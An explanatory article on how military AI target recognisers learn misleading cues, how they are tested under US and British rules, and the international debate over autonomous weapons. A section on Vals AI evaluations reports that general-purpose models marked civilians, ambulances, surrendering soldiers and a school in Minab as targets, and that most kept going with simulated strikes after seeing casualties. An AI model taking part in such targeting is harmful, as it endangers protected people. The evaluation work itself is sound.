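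The network would then need another cue to separate medics from fighters, and this could be a new shortcut. If all 200 medics stood beside an ambulance, it might learn the ambulance instead of the cross. The training set therefore needs examples in which the convenient cues point the wrong way:

| Labelled example | Shortcut it counters |
|---|---|
| Medic with a red cross, no ambulance in view | Only people near ambulances are medics |
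| Fighter with a red armband beside an ambulance | People near ambulances are protected |
| Medic treating a patient, armlet hidden | No cross means fighter |
| Armed medic with a red cross | A weapon means fighter |
| Wounded fighter with a red armband | An armband means lawful target |
| Fighter lying down and aiming a rifle | Lying down means wounded |
| Fighter throwing a grenade with one arm raised | Raised arms mean surrender |

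These examples need more than one label per person. Annotators would have to record a person's role (fighter, medic, civilian) separately from what the person is doing, because a wounded fighter and an attacking one have the same role. Some pairs also can't be told apart in a single image. From above, an unconscious soldier can look just like a marksman lying still, and it may take many seconds of video to see a difference, if there is one.

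Labels can also be wrong more often for some groups than for others. Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) points out that the people who give feedback to AI models judge differently depending on their backgrounds, which can introduce subtle biases. In an invented example, a dataset contains 200 fighters, all men, along with 500 civilian men and 500 civilian women. If annotators mislabel 50 of the civilian men as fighters, the apparent share of fighters among men rises from 29% to 36%, while among women it stays at zero. A network trained on these labels could use sex as a cue, which would mean more false alarms for men and missed detections of women who fight. If the same annotators labelled the test images, some of these errors would count as correct answers.

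However good the labelling, a camera cannot resolve a small emblem beyond a certain distance. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, an 8 cm cross on a sleeve is four pixels high at 20 metres and one pixel high at 80 metres, where a single reddish pixel could equally be part of an armband. A 2-metre cross on a roof would still span ten pixels at 200 metres. Longer lenses help, but an ordinary painted cross may be invisible to a thermal camera at any distance, because the paint can be the same temperature as the surface around it.

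### An emblem for weapons to detect

*A next-generation protective emblem* (Hinck, Schöttler and colleagues, 2024) proposes combining the red cross emblem with signals at several frequencies to make it visible to more kinds of sensor. The article appeared in the *International Review of the Red Cross*, and the German defence ministry funded the work.

Hinck and colleagues illustrate the problem with two British armoured vehicles of the same type, one used by engineers and the other by medics, which only small emblems distinguish. They also describe the SMArt 155, an artillery round that searches an area about 150 metres in radius and attacks without an operator's approval. It checks an object's shape, material and temperature, and attacks if two of the three match those of a target. An armoured ambulance could presumably match all three, since a painted cross changes none of them.

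The proposal distinguishes between active and passive recognition. In active recognition, the protected place or vehicle sends out a signal. A hospital, for example, would transmit its position and a secure code by radar. The approaching weapon would work out its own position from GPS, compare it with the hospital's, and check a database for a protected facility registered there. It would then call off the attack or prompt a human operator to do so. The weapon's software could give such a signal priority over all others. This would implement attackers' duty under Article 57 of the protocol to cancel an attack once it becomes apparent that the target has special protection.

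Range matters because the weapon needs time to react. Hinck and colleagues give approximate ranges of 1 to 100 km for radar but only about 100 metres for Wi-Fi and passive signs. A cruise missile flying at 250 metres per second covers 100 metres in 0.4 seconds, while a drone at 20 metres per second takes 5 seconds. They also mention up to 30 seconds of warning before a missile arrives, which at 250 metres per second would mean receiving the signal 7.5 km away. Combining low and high frequencies is meant to provide long range and a backup in bad weather.

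Smaller units could use radio-frequency identification (RFID), in which a reader sends out a radio pulse and a tag sends back an identification number. Tags without a battery draw their power from the pulse. Battery-powered tags can reach hundreds of metres or even several kilometres, but walls and other radio signals interfere, and many tags transmitting at once can block one another.

The proposal uses passive recognition for everyone who can't transmit a signal, including most wounded soldiers. The weapon has to recognise these people, or a conventional red cross, from images, so the proposal still depends on image recognition for the people who are hardest to recognise.

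To prevent misuse, Hinck and colleagues propose encrypting and authenticating the signals so that a weapon can check that they are genuine. Checking a signal's position against the database also helps. If an army replayed a hospital's recorded signal from an ammunition depot 5 km away, the database would show no hospital there. An ambulance is harder to check because its registered position is soon out of date. Jamming could also block the database query. The designers would then have to choose between accepting unverified signals, which rewards cheating, and ignoring them, which endangers real hospitals. The presumption in favour of civilians is an argument for accepting unverified signals.

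Once most hospitals transmit a signal, a recogniser trained on their data might also learn that a building without one is not a hospital. This would be dangerous because a hospital under attack is especially likely to lose its power supply or antenna. The training data would need to include hospitals that are not transmitting, for the same reason that the armband data needed fighters without armbands.

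The signal also offers no protection from an attacker who ignores it, and it reveals the sender's position. Hinck and colleagues point out that forces have attacked medical facilities after receiving the facilities' GPS coordinates. They cite the 2015 US air strikes on a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, which killed 42 people. Field tests of the new emblem would have to measure how often a weapon receives a genuine signal under jamming, how often it accepts a false one, and whether it can still turn away in time.

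### Testing for the emblems that already exist

Recognising today's emblems requires no new transmitters, but Just Security's *A Feasible Precaution Ignored*, published after the school strike in Minab in February 2026, argues that the US military neglects this task. According to the article, the Pentagon does not specifically require targeting algorithms to recognise aid workers and other humanitarian actors, and has no clear standard for measuring whether they do. Much of the training data comes from combat in the "war on terror" and in Ukraine, so it mostly shows fighting and lawful targets. The article concludes that protective emblems "appear to be absent from training sets" or that military models treat them as background.

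The word "appear" matters because the article names no dataset and gives no error rate, and military training sets are mostly secret. Developers may also include emblems without being told to, so the lack of a test requirement does not show that systems can't recognise them. The argument is strong evidence of a gap in the rules but only weak evidence about what current systems recognise.

There are good reasons to expect target recognition systems to mistake aid workers for military units. Aid workers often travel in convoys and armoured vehicles, keep their supplies in guarded compounds, use a lot of radio equipment and talk to armed groups. A network trained on combat footage could learn to treat each of these as a sign of a military unit. Many aid organisations also use their own logos instead of a protective emblem. In April 2024, Israel struck a visibly marked convoy belonging to one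 of them, World Central Kitchen.

The article is less convincing on two earlier strikes, in Kabul in 2021 and southern Lebanon in 2023, neither of which is known to have been a recognition error. Both hit civilian cars after people had loaded water jugs into them. The article suggests that software may have matched the loading to old patterns of car bombing. The loading would then be a stale cue, but the article acknowledges that it is impossible to know how the targets were selected. The official investigation of the Kabul strike cited confirmation bias, a common error among human analysts.

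Just Security proposes pass/fail tests in which a targeting algorithm must not recommend a strike when a protective emblem is present. Commanders would also have to confirm that a system had been validated for the aid organisations and civilian conditions in their area.

If every emblem in the test images is on an ambulance, a network can pass by recognising ambulances. The testers should therefore use pairs of images that differ only in the emblem. They should also count how many lawful targets the system still finds, since a system that never recommends anything would pass too. They need many trials, because a system that wrongly recommends a strike in 1% of cases has about a 5% chance of completing 300 trials without an error. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 error-free trials. Other conditions, such as mud on the emblem, greater distance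 and infrared cameras, would each need their own trials.

Just Security acknowledges that an enemy could misuse emblems or tamper with training data, but replies that the enemy's crimes don't remove the duty to protect civilians. *Testing the Limits* argues that evaluators should examine the whole system, including the operators, the interface and the pace of work, because a model that performs acceptably in a static test may behave very differently when people have to process thousands of its outputs. Software could pass an emblem test and still contribute to a strike on an ambulance, for instance if an operator with a few seconds per target overlooked its warning.

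Viveros Álvarez (2024), in *The risks and inefficacies of AI systems in military targeting support*, argues against relying on AI at all to help select and engage targets, because its risks are permanent. Whether to test such systems or reject them depends partly on what armed forces would otherwise do. An emblem test is an improvement if they would use the same systems untested, but if passing it encouraged them to use the systems more widely, the total number of errors could rise even as the error rate fell.

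### General-purpose models shown images of a battlefield

The evaluation company Vals AI has tested how models not built for targeting respond to such scenes. Its *Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons* (2026) describes three exercises with large general-purpose models that accept both text and images.

In the first exercise, the models had to mark military targets in drone images. Vals AI built a 3D scene of a fictional battlefield in eastern Ukraine, with trenches, villages, armoured vehicles, soldiers, civilians, journalists, ambulances and medics. It placed almost 200 camera views in the scene to imitate those of attack, bomber and observer drones. According to Militarnyi's *AI Against the Rules of War* (2026), the models marked targets by drawing boxes around them, and some tests used real combat footage.

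In the second exercise, the models reported whether people were visible in a series of drone images, and each positive report led to a simulated strike. Most models continued after seeing images of the casualties. The exercise measures the models' willingness to take part more than their ability to recognise people.

The third used real satellite images of Minab from 2024 and 2025, in which a primary school stands next to a military complex. The models had to mark and rank targets. EconoTimes' *AI Models Marked Civilians and Iran School as Military Targets in Tests* (2026) reports that Vals AI tested 14 models from eight developers, with 32 trials per condition in this exercise. Albeu's *Sistemet e inteligjencës artificiale do të godisnin shkollat, mjekët ndihmës dhe civilët* gives results for several of the models:

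| Model (developer) | Drone images: at least one target marked | Minab: school marked as a target |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot) | 79% | 34% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (DeepSeek) | 78% | 31% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 71% | 69% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol (OpenAI) | 17% | 0% |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 6% | 0% |

The middle column counts any response that marks a target, whether that is an armoured vehicle, which would be correct, or an ambulance, so it isn't an error rate. A low figure may mean that the model declined the task, and doesn't show that it distinguished well between soldiers and civilians. Willingness to select targets can change a great deal between versions. Albeu reports that an earlier Anthropic model, Opus 4.5, selected a target in 6% of cases with satellite images, compared with 92% for Opus 5.5. Albeu also reports that Vals AI attributes the increase to a change in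 Anthropic's written principles for its models.

Vals AI reports that the models "often" targeted civilians, ambulances, and surrendering or incapacitated soldiers in the drone images, but says it did not specifically evaluate targeting accuracy or compliance with the law of armed conflict. The test therefore shows that these errors occur, but does not measure how often a given model would mistake a medic for a lawful target. Measuring that would require counting the ambulances, medics, wounded soldiers and surrendering soldiers in the images, then calculating the share of each that the model marked when it agreed to do the task.

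The school figures are closer to a recognition error rate, because each trial had a known wrong answer. Opus 5.5 marked the school in about 22 of 32 trials, with a margin of error of about 16 percentage points either way. The zeros for the OpenAI models are also inconclusive, since a model that marked the school 9% of the time would have about a 5% chance of never doing so in 32 trials. These margins apply only to the Minab images, and more trials with the same images wouldn't show how the models would do with another school.

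According to NDTV's *AI Models Regularly Misidentify Civilians As Military Targets In Tests*, Anthropic told Bloomberg that the test assessed Claude's image recognition, not its competence or involvement in any real military operation. The company said the examples were "very clearly" against its rules and that today's most advanced models aren't reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons. OpenAI said it also prohibits such uses. Both companies are developing further safeguards.

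EconoTimes reports that, according to Vals AI, general-purpose models are too slow and need too much computing power for live targeting. They could still affect targeting if they were used to label large amounts of footage for training the small detectors on drones. If they labelled muddy ambulances as military vehicles, the detectors would learn that mistake, just as they would learn from decoys labelled as launchers. People would have to label at least the test set independently of the models, and check the ambulances and medics with particular care.

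### The school in Minab

The real strike on the school had a different cause, as far as anyone has established. On 28 February 2026, a US missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh girls' school. Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) places the school next to a base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Iran says at least 168 people died, most of them schoolgirls. Vals AI gives a figure of over 150 civilians.

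Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* summarises New York Times reporting on internal US investigations, which suggest that the targeting process wrongly identified the school as a military base because of outdated data. The internal report attributed the misidentification to human error rather than the technology. These findings aren't independent, because the military was investigating its own strike. But the former officials cited by Air Force Times also blamed outdated data, and no public evidence shows that a recogniser classified a current image of the school as a military building.

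The Maven Smart System may also have contributed. According to Albeu, Bloomberg reported that over-reliance on it played a part alongside the outdated data. Maven combines and displays many sources of data, so relying on it too heavily could mean trusting an old database entry, with no image recognition involved. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) similarly argues that AI did not necessarily create the faulty intelligence but turned it into operational decisions at unprecedented speed, with fewer opportunities to verify it. Völkerrechtsblog adds that separating human error from the AI systems used in targeting may be a mistake, because these systems influence how people process intelligence and make decisions.

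An outdated database needs different remedies from a recogniser that relies on a shortcut. More training images would not correct an old entry, and neither would a test for protective emblems, since schools don't normally carry a red cross. Someone would have to date each entry, compare it with recent images and remove it if the building's use had changed. A recogniser could help with the comparison, but the Vals AI results suggest that a general-purpose model shouldn't do it alone. Albeu reports that a wall had separated the school from the military complex for years and that one of the images showed children in a playground, yet several models still marked the school as a target.

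## What test and approval rules require

The Pentagon has general rules for testing weapons and AI, though it may not specifically require targeting software to recognise aid workers. For a recogniser that may depend on a shortcut, the rules would ideally make developers document what the training data cover, test in conditions the data lack, test against an opponent, and retest after every retraining. The existing rules require some of this, but their wording often leaves a lot to the tester's judgement.

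### US Directive 3000.09

The main US rule on autonomous weapons is the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023). It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected. A specific group can be a particular formation of tanks, but not a model of tank. A drone sent to attack any propane tank it finds near a petrol station would therefore count as autonomous, even though people chose the place and the class of object.

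The first version dates from 2012 and the current text from January 2023. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 (NSPM-11) ordered an update within 90 days (by 3 September) and a review every year after that. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a replacement by early November 2026, so the 2023 text is probably still in force.

The directive requires tests that give "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will work in realistic conditions "against adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". Its definition of failure includes failures caused by decoys and unanticipated situations on the battlefield. It sets no error rate, but developers have to reduce unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the mission's objectives.

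The rules are weaker on training coverage. Relevant personnel must be able to audit a system's data sources, so an auditor could count the fighters without armbands in a training set, but nobody has to do this count or report which combinations are missing. Tests must be "realistic", but their conditions can be the same as those in the training data. If a weapon is meant for the desert and its training images come from the desert, a desert test is realistic but won't show whether the system relies on sand to recognize targets.

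The rule on retesting has become more flexible. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) required further testing of any change made after the initial operational test, including a regression test of the software, which checks that the change hasn't broken something that worked before. The 2023 version requires "appropriate" testing of changes, as directed by the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, who heads the Pentagon's independent test office. The tests must use the best methods the Pentagon has available.

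Both versions are meant to show that a change has not degraded "critical safety features", but neither specifies whether these include recognition accuracy. Suppose engineers retrain a recogniser on images of snow, and it gets better in snow but worse in the desert. The abort command still works, so a tester who interpreted "safety features" narrowly could pass the retrained recogniser without repeating the desert test.

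The 2023 text also added a requirement to test whether AI algorithms can be "rapidly reprogrammed on new input data". Rapid reprogramming would help when a cue stops being reliable, for instance when the enemy changes its armbands, but it also produces more versions that need testing.

Many autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, environment, targets or expected countermeasures "substantially differ" from what the officials approved. Moving a recogniser from desert to jungle might require a new review, but a gradual change in what civilians wear probably would not, because the intended use has not changed. For this kind of shift, the directive relies on monitoring after the weapon enters service.

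Semi-autonomous weapons and some supervised defences against objects such as incoming missiles are exempt from the senior review, but they must still be tested. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need. Unlike the 2012 waiver clause, the 2023 one doesn't explicitly keep the requirement for a legal review, but another provision still requires legal reviews. The directive doesn't ban any kind of weapon outright, as Breaking Defense reported when the 2023 version came out. It therefore allows an autonomous weapon that recognises and attacks people if the senior officials approve it.

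The directive may not cover every recogniser that influences a strike, because it excludes systems that are not weapons. For example, software that finds objects in satellite images and passes its findings to a separate targeting team might fall outside it. CSIS argues for treating the kill chain, the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* instead recommends using the pending update to tighten the existing definitions.

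### The Pentagon's test manual

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) deals much more directly with shortcuts. It took effect on 9 December 2024, and the Pentagon does not appear to have announced a replacement. It focuses on supervised learning, which trains models on labelled examples and is the method most target recognisers use. It excludes generative AI, so it would not cover the general-purpose models that Vals AI tested on battlefield images.

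The manual distinguishes four sets of data. Developers train on the first and use the second, drawn from the same population, to choose settings. Developers and testers share the third, which may also come from that population, so a high score on it is open to the same objection as a high score on any held-out test. The fourth is an independent test set that testers keep from the developers. It must be representative of operations and include "out-of-distribution samples", meaning examples unlike the training data.

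| Requirement | Directive 3000.09 (2023) | DoDM 5000.101 (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Document training coverage | Data sources must be auditable | Test plans must describe the training data, for example its coverage of expected conditions |
| Test in new conditions | "Realistic operational environments" | Independent test set with "out-of-distribution samples" |
| Test against an opponent | "Adaptive adversaries" | Live-fire tests must include attempts to deceive the system; tests of the model "may" include attacks |
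| Retest after retraining | "Appropriate" tests, as the test director decides | Test plans must identify the "testing, regression, and validation processes" |

The manual suggests one measure of whether a dataset is sufficient: the "presence or absence of feature interactions" compared with the operational environment. In the armband example, testers would check whether the data include both fighters without red and other people with red. The manual offers this measure only as an example, so a programme could choose another.

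Testers must also consider that training twice on the same data can produce different models, as D'Amour and colleagues found when they changed only the random starting point. The manual also calls for attention to how compressing a model to run on different hardware affects it, which matters for drones with small onboard chips. After fielding, testers must help detect drift in the incoming data and support ways of going back to an earlier version.

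A careless tester could follow the manual's wording and still miss a shortcut that the model has learned. The independent set must have "no common instance" with the other sets, but near-duplicates count as different instances, so ATRNet-STAR's random division of its images would meet that condition. Testers would have to use the requirement for unfamiliar examples to insist on images of new terrain, and the manual does not specify how unfamiliar the examples must be.

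### Britain and Article 36

Britain's JSP 936, a Ministry of Defence directive on dependable AI from November 2024, tells project teams how to put the ministry's 2022 ethical principles into practice. One principle requires AI systems to be "demonstrably reliable, robust and secure". The ministry's explanation calls in general terms for regular testing, particularly when a system learns over time or enters a new context. The words "robust and secure" also imply some testing against an opponent. The principle doesn't specify which combinations of target and setting a developer has to record, so a British team would have to decide this in its own test plan.

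Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires every state that has joined the protocol, including Britain, to determine whether the use of any new weapon it studies, develops, acquires or adopts would "in some or all circumstances" be prohibited by international law. The United States has not joined, but Directive 3000.09 also requires legal reviews, including reviews of intended modifications.

Article 36 does not set out a test procedure or require states to publish their reviews. The four requirements are not in its text and follow from it only indirectly, because a lawyer can't decide whether a recogniser is likely to mistake ambulances for lorries without evidence of how it classifies ambulances. The lawyer would also need to know where the evidence came from, because tests in open country would be a poor basis for approving the same weapon for use over a city.

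Retraining makes legal review harder because a recogniser may change every week, while a shell that passes review behaves in much the same way ten years later. Reviewing every small update would be impractical, but a state could approve a range of conditions and require another review if tests show that performance has moved outside agreed limits. It would need separate limits for protected groups, such as ambulances, because accuracy on them could get worse while average accuracy improved.

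### What one accuracy figure leaves out

The manual requires test strategies to include measures such as accuracy, precision and recall (the share of real targets that a system finds). A hypothetical test with 100 military vehicles and 900 other vehicles, including 50 ambulances, shows why these three measures may not be enough.

| System | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Ambulances flagged as targets |
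|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 100% | 50% | 0 of 50 |
| B | 95% | 67% | 100% | 3 of 50 |
| C | 95% | 67% | 100% | 50 of 50 |

All three systems make 50 errors. System A misses half the military vehicles but raises no false alarms. Systems B and C find every military vehicle but wrongly flag 50 other vehicles. B's false alarms are spread over many kinds of vehicle, while C's are all ambulances. B and C therefore have the same precision and recall, and the difference between them shows up only when errors are broken down by vehicle type.

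A useful test report would give the results and number of trials for each combination of class and condition. It would also compare the system's stated confidence with its accuracy and give the proportion of targets in the test, since precision falls where targets are rarer.

### What 300 clean trials can show

Suppose a recogniser completes $n$ independent trials without an error. The 95% upper bound is the error rate $p$ at which a clean run this long would happen only one time in 20:

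$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

With no errors in 300 trials, the bound is about 1%, so testers could report an error rate below 1% for the conditions sampled. A single error would raise the bound to about 1.6%, and the testers would need roughly 475 trials in total, without a second error, to bring it back to 1%.

The conditions matter as much as the number. Here the testers divide their 300 trials equally among three conditions and leave out a fourth:

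| Condition | Clean trials | 95% upper bound on the error rate |
|---|---|---|
| No snow, no camouflage | 100 | 3% |
| Snow, no camouflage | 100 | 3% |
| Camouflage, no snow | 100 | 3% |
| Snow and camouflage | 0 | 100% |

The 1% bound holds for an equal mix of the first three conditions. The test sets no statistical limit on the error rate for camouflaged vehicles in snow, even though it included snow and camouflage separately. If such vehicles make up 10% of those in the field and the recogniser gets all of them wrong, its overall error rate would be 10.9% even with an error rate of 1% on the rest. Engineers may have good reasons to expect a lower error rate, but those reasons would have to come from knowledge of the system rather than from the 300 trials.

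The trials also have to be independent. If the 300 images came from 15 flights, and the recogniser tended to get either all the images from a flight right or all of them wrong, the testers would have closer to 15 trials. With 15 trials, the bound would be 18%. Testers can easily overcount trials when they use video, since a drone can record 300 frames of the same lorry in ten seconds.

The number of trials grows quickly if a test covers every combination of conditions. Five kinds of terrain, four kinds of weather, four viewing angles and three levels of camouflage make 240 combinations, or 72,000 trials at 300 trials each. The manual mentions combinatorial testing, a way of covering interactions between conditions systematically. In this example, 20 well-chosen combinations cover every pair of conditions at least once, which reduces the total to 6,000 trials. Such a test would include camouflage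 in snow, but might leave out camouflage in snow seen from overhead.

Retraining changes the network's weights, so the earlier clean trials don't establish a bound for the new version. A unit that retrained every two weeks would need another 6,000 trials each time to make the same claim. Software can run these quickly on recorded images, and the manual tells testers to automate as much as possible. But recorded images become outdated and can't show how the enemy will respond to the new version. The Department of Defense acknowledges on its page *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems* that comprehensive testing has become challenging for many AI components.

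### Who carries out the tests

The 2023 directive leaves important decisions about retesting to the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the director's office to shrink from 94 staff to 46. The Pentagon said a review had found redundant functions that slowed weapons delivery, and it expected to save more than $300 million a year. Critics said fewer independent testers would mean weaker oversight. The cut leaves fewer people outside the armed services to question a test plan that omits, for example, camouflage in snow, though it doesn't repeal any test requirement and the services have their own test agencies.

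The most recent evidence on how projects follow the Pentagon's AI guidelines is a 14 October report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), the GAO surveyed ten officials about ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Some of the projects identify targets automatically.

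Most of the officials had taken "at least initial steps" to follow the Pentagon's six tenets for responsible AI, set out in a 2021 memo. Six had identified risks in using their systems operationally. Four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. That last answer matters most for stale cues, because a team must notice that a recogniser's accuracy has dropped to retrain it in time. Some projects were at an early stage, though, so their teams may not have planned the monitoring yet.

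Ten projects are too few for a reliable estimate. Even if the GAO had picked them at random, three out of ten could reflect a true share of anywhere from about 7% to 65% of all projects. The survey also recorded what officials said about their procedures, not how often a recogniser made mistakes.

The Pentagon had authorised ten posts in the division that helps manage education on the guidelines, but only three were filled in February 2026. The GAO reported that the Pentagon was unlikely to fill the rest. It recommended that the Pentagon address the understaffing and define the AI oversight office's responsibilities more clearly, and the Pentagon agreed with both. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, pointed out that the tenets come from a memo, not a formal instruction. An official who ignores them may therefore not be breaking a rule, unlike one who ignores Directive 3000.09.

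### The case for moving faster

Under its January 2026 AI strategy, the Pentagon aims to become an "AI-first" force. The strategy argues that moving too slowly is riskier than accepting imperfectly aligned systems. The revised US targeting doctrine, approved in April, makes a similar argument about speed. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, the doctrine anticipates that future warfare and adversaries' progress in AI may require completely autonomous systems, but also acknowledges serious moral and legal dilemmas. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously.

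The argument for speed is probably strongest for drone defences, because soldiers without them may die while approval is pending. *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026) quotes a spokesperson for the Pentagon's counter-drone task force, who rejects a "slow-moving bureaucracy" in the face of a "fast-moving threat".

ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* summarises a counter-drone memo that Hegseth signed on 28 September 2026. Under the memo, commanders must weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a system. Lawyers should finish weapon reviews within ten days of receiving the information they need. Approvers must use earlier test results from other parts of the government, and can give interim approval when tests indicate a low or manageable risk. *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently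 unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Hegseth later issued a corrected version, so some of these details may have changed.

Reusing a good test saves time and loses little when the system and the conditions are the same, but it can be hard to decide whether they are. The memo bars the services from repeating a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk. Finding out whether retraining a recogniser has created new risk may itself require a test. A recogniser that reliably distinguished drones from birds in the desert may also do worse against the same drones over a coast with gulls. An approver could ask for a short test on gulls without repeating the whole review.

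The Pentagon also wants to give more weight to performance in the field. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare* quotes a 19 October letter from the leaders of Project Agincourt, an effort to speed up the adoption of autonomous systems: "Competitions, exercises and combat performance will determine which systems scale, and which are cut."

Combat provides real weather and a real opponent, which no archive of images can match. But errors are hard to count in combat because investigators often can't establish what images the recogniser received, as after the Zaporizhzhia strike. For combat results to serve as test evidence, the system would need to record its images, labels and confidence scores, and people would have to check a random sample of them, including scenes in which it detected nothing.

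### International positions

International forums have no agreed definition of an autonomous weapon (Congressional Research Service, 2026), which is partly why national rules differ. The main talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts particular types of weapon, such as blinding lasers. The talks work by consensus, so a single state can block a decision. The text agreed there in September 2026 may influence national rules, but it is not binding, so it can't oblige a state to test a recogniser in snow or to publish the results.

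The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes and helps develop the law of war, published papers on autonomous weapons in October 2025 and March 2026. Since 2021 it has recommended a ban on autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. It also recommends banning those that target people and limiting the targets, area, duration and circumstances of use for all others.

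The word "sufficiently" matters for target recognition because no tester can foresee every error a neural network will make. On this view, a recogniser that searches for howitzers for ten minutes in an area without civilians might still be acceptable, because these limits restrict the harm an unforeseen error can do. The same recogniser might not be acceptable if it searched a city for a day. A weapon that picks out human fighters would be unacceptable even if it had passed 3,000 trials without an error.

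Some states, including the United States and Russia, have resisted a binding treaty and consider the existing law of war sufficient, including its weapon reviews and protection of civilians. On this view, unforeseen errors are a reason for careful testing, training and command, as they are with other weapons. This position depends heavily on the quality of national tests, so a state that takes it but cuts its test staff weakens its own argument. Most reviews are also secret, so other states can't easily check whether the tests covered the conditions in which a weapon would be used.

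Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, wants a treaty to ban autonomous weapons that target people or can't be used with meaningful human control. It objects partly on moral grounds, holding that a machine should not reduce a person to data and then decide to kill them, even if it makes fewer errors. The treaty would require human control over weapons that attack only vehicles or equipment, so developers and commanders would still have to find out when the recognition software fails.

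A treaty that covered only autonomous weapons would not apply to many target recognition systems. If software marks a building and an officer approves the strike after a few seconds, a person has formally made the decision. The software may still have relied on a misleading cue, and the officer may have no way of knowing.
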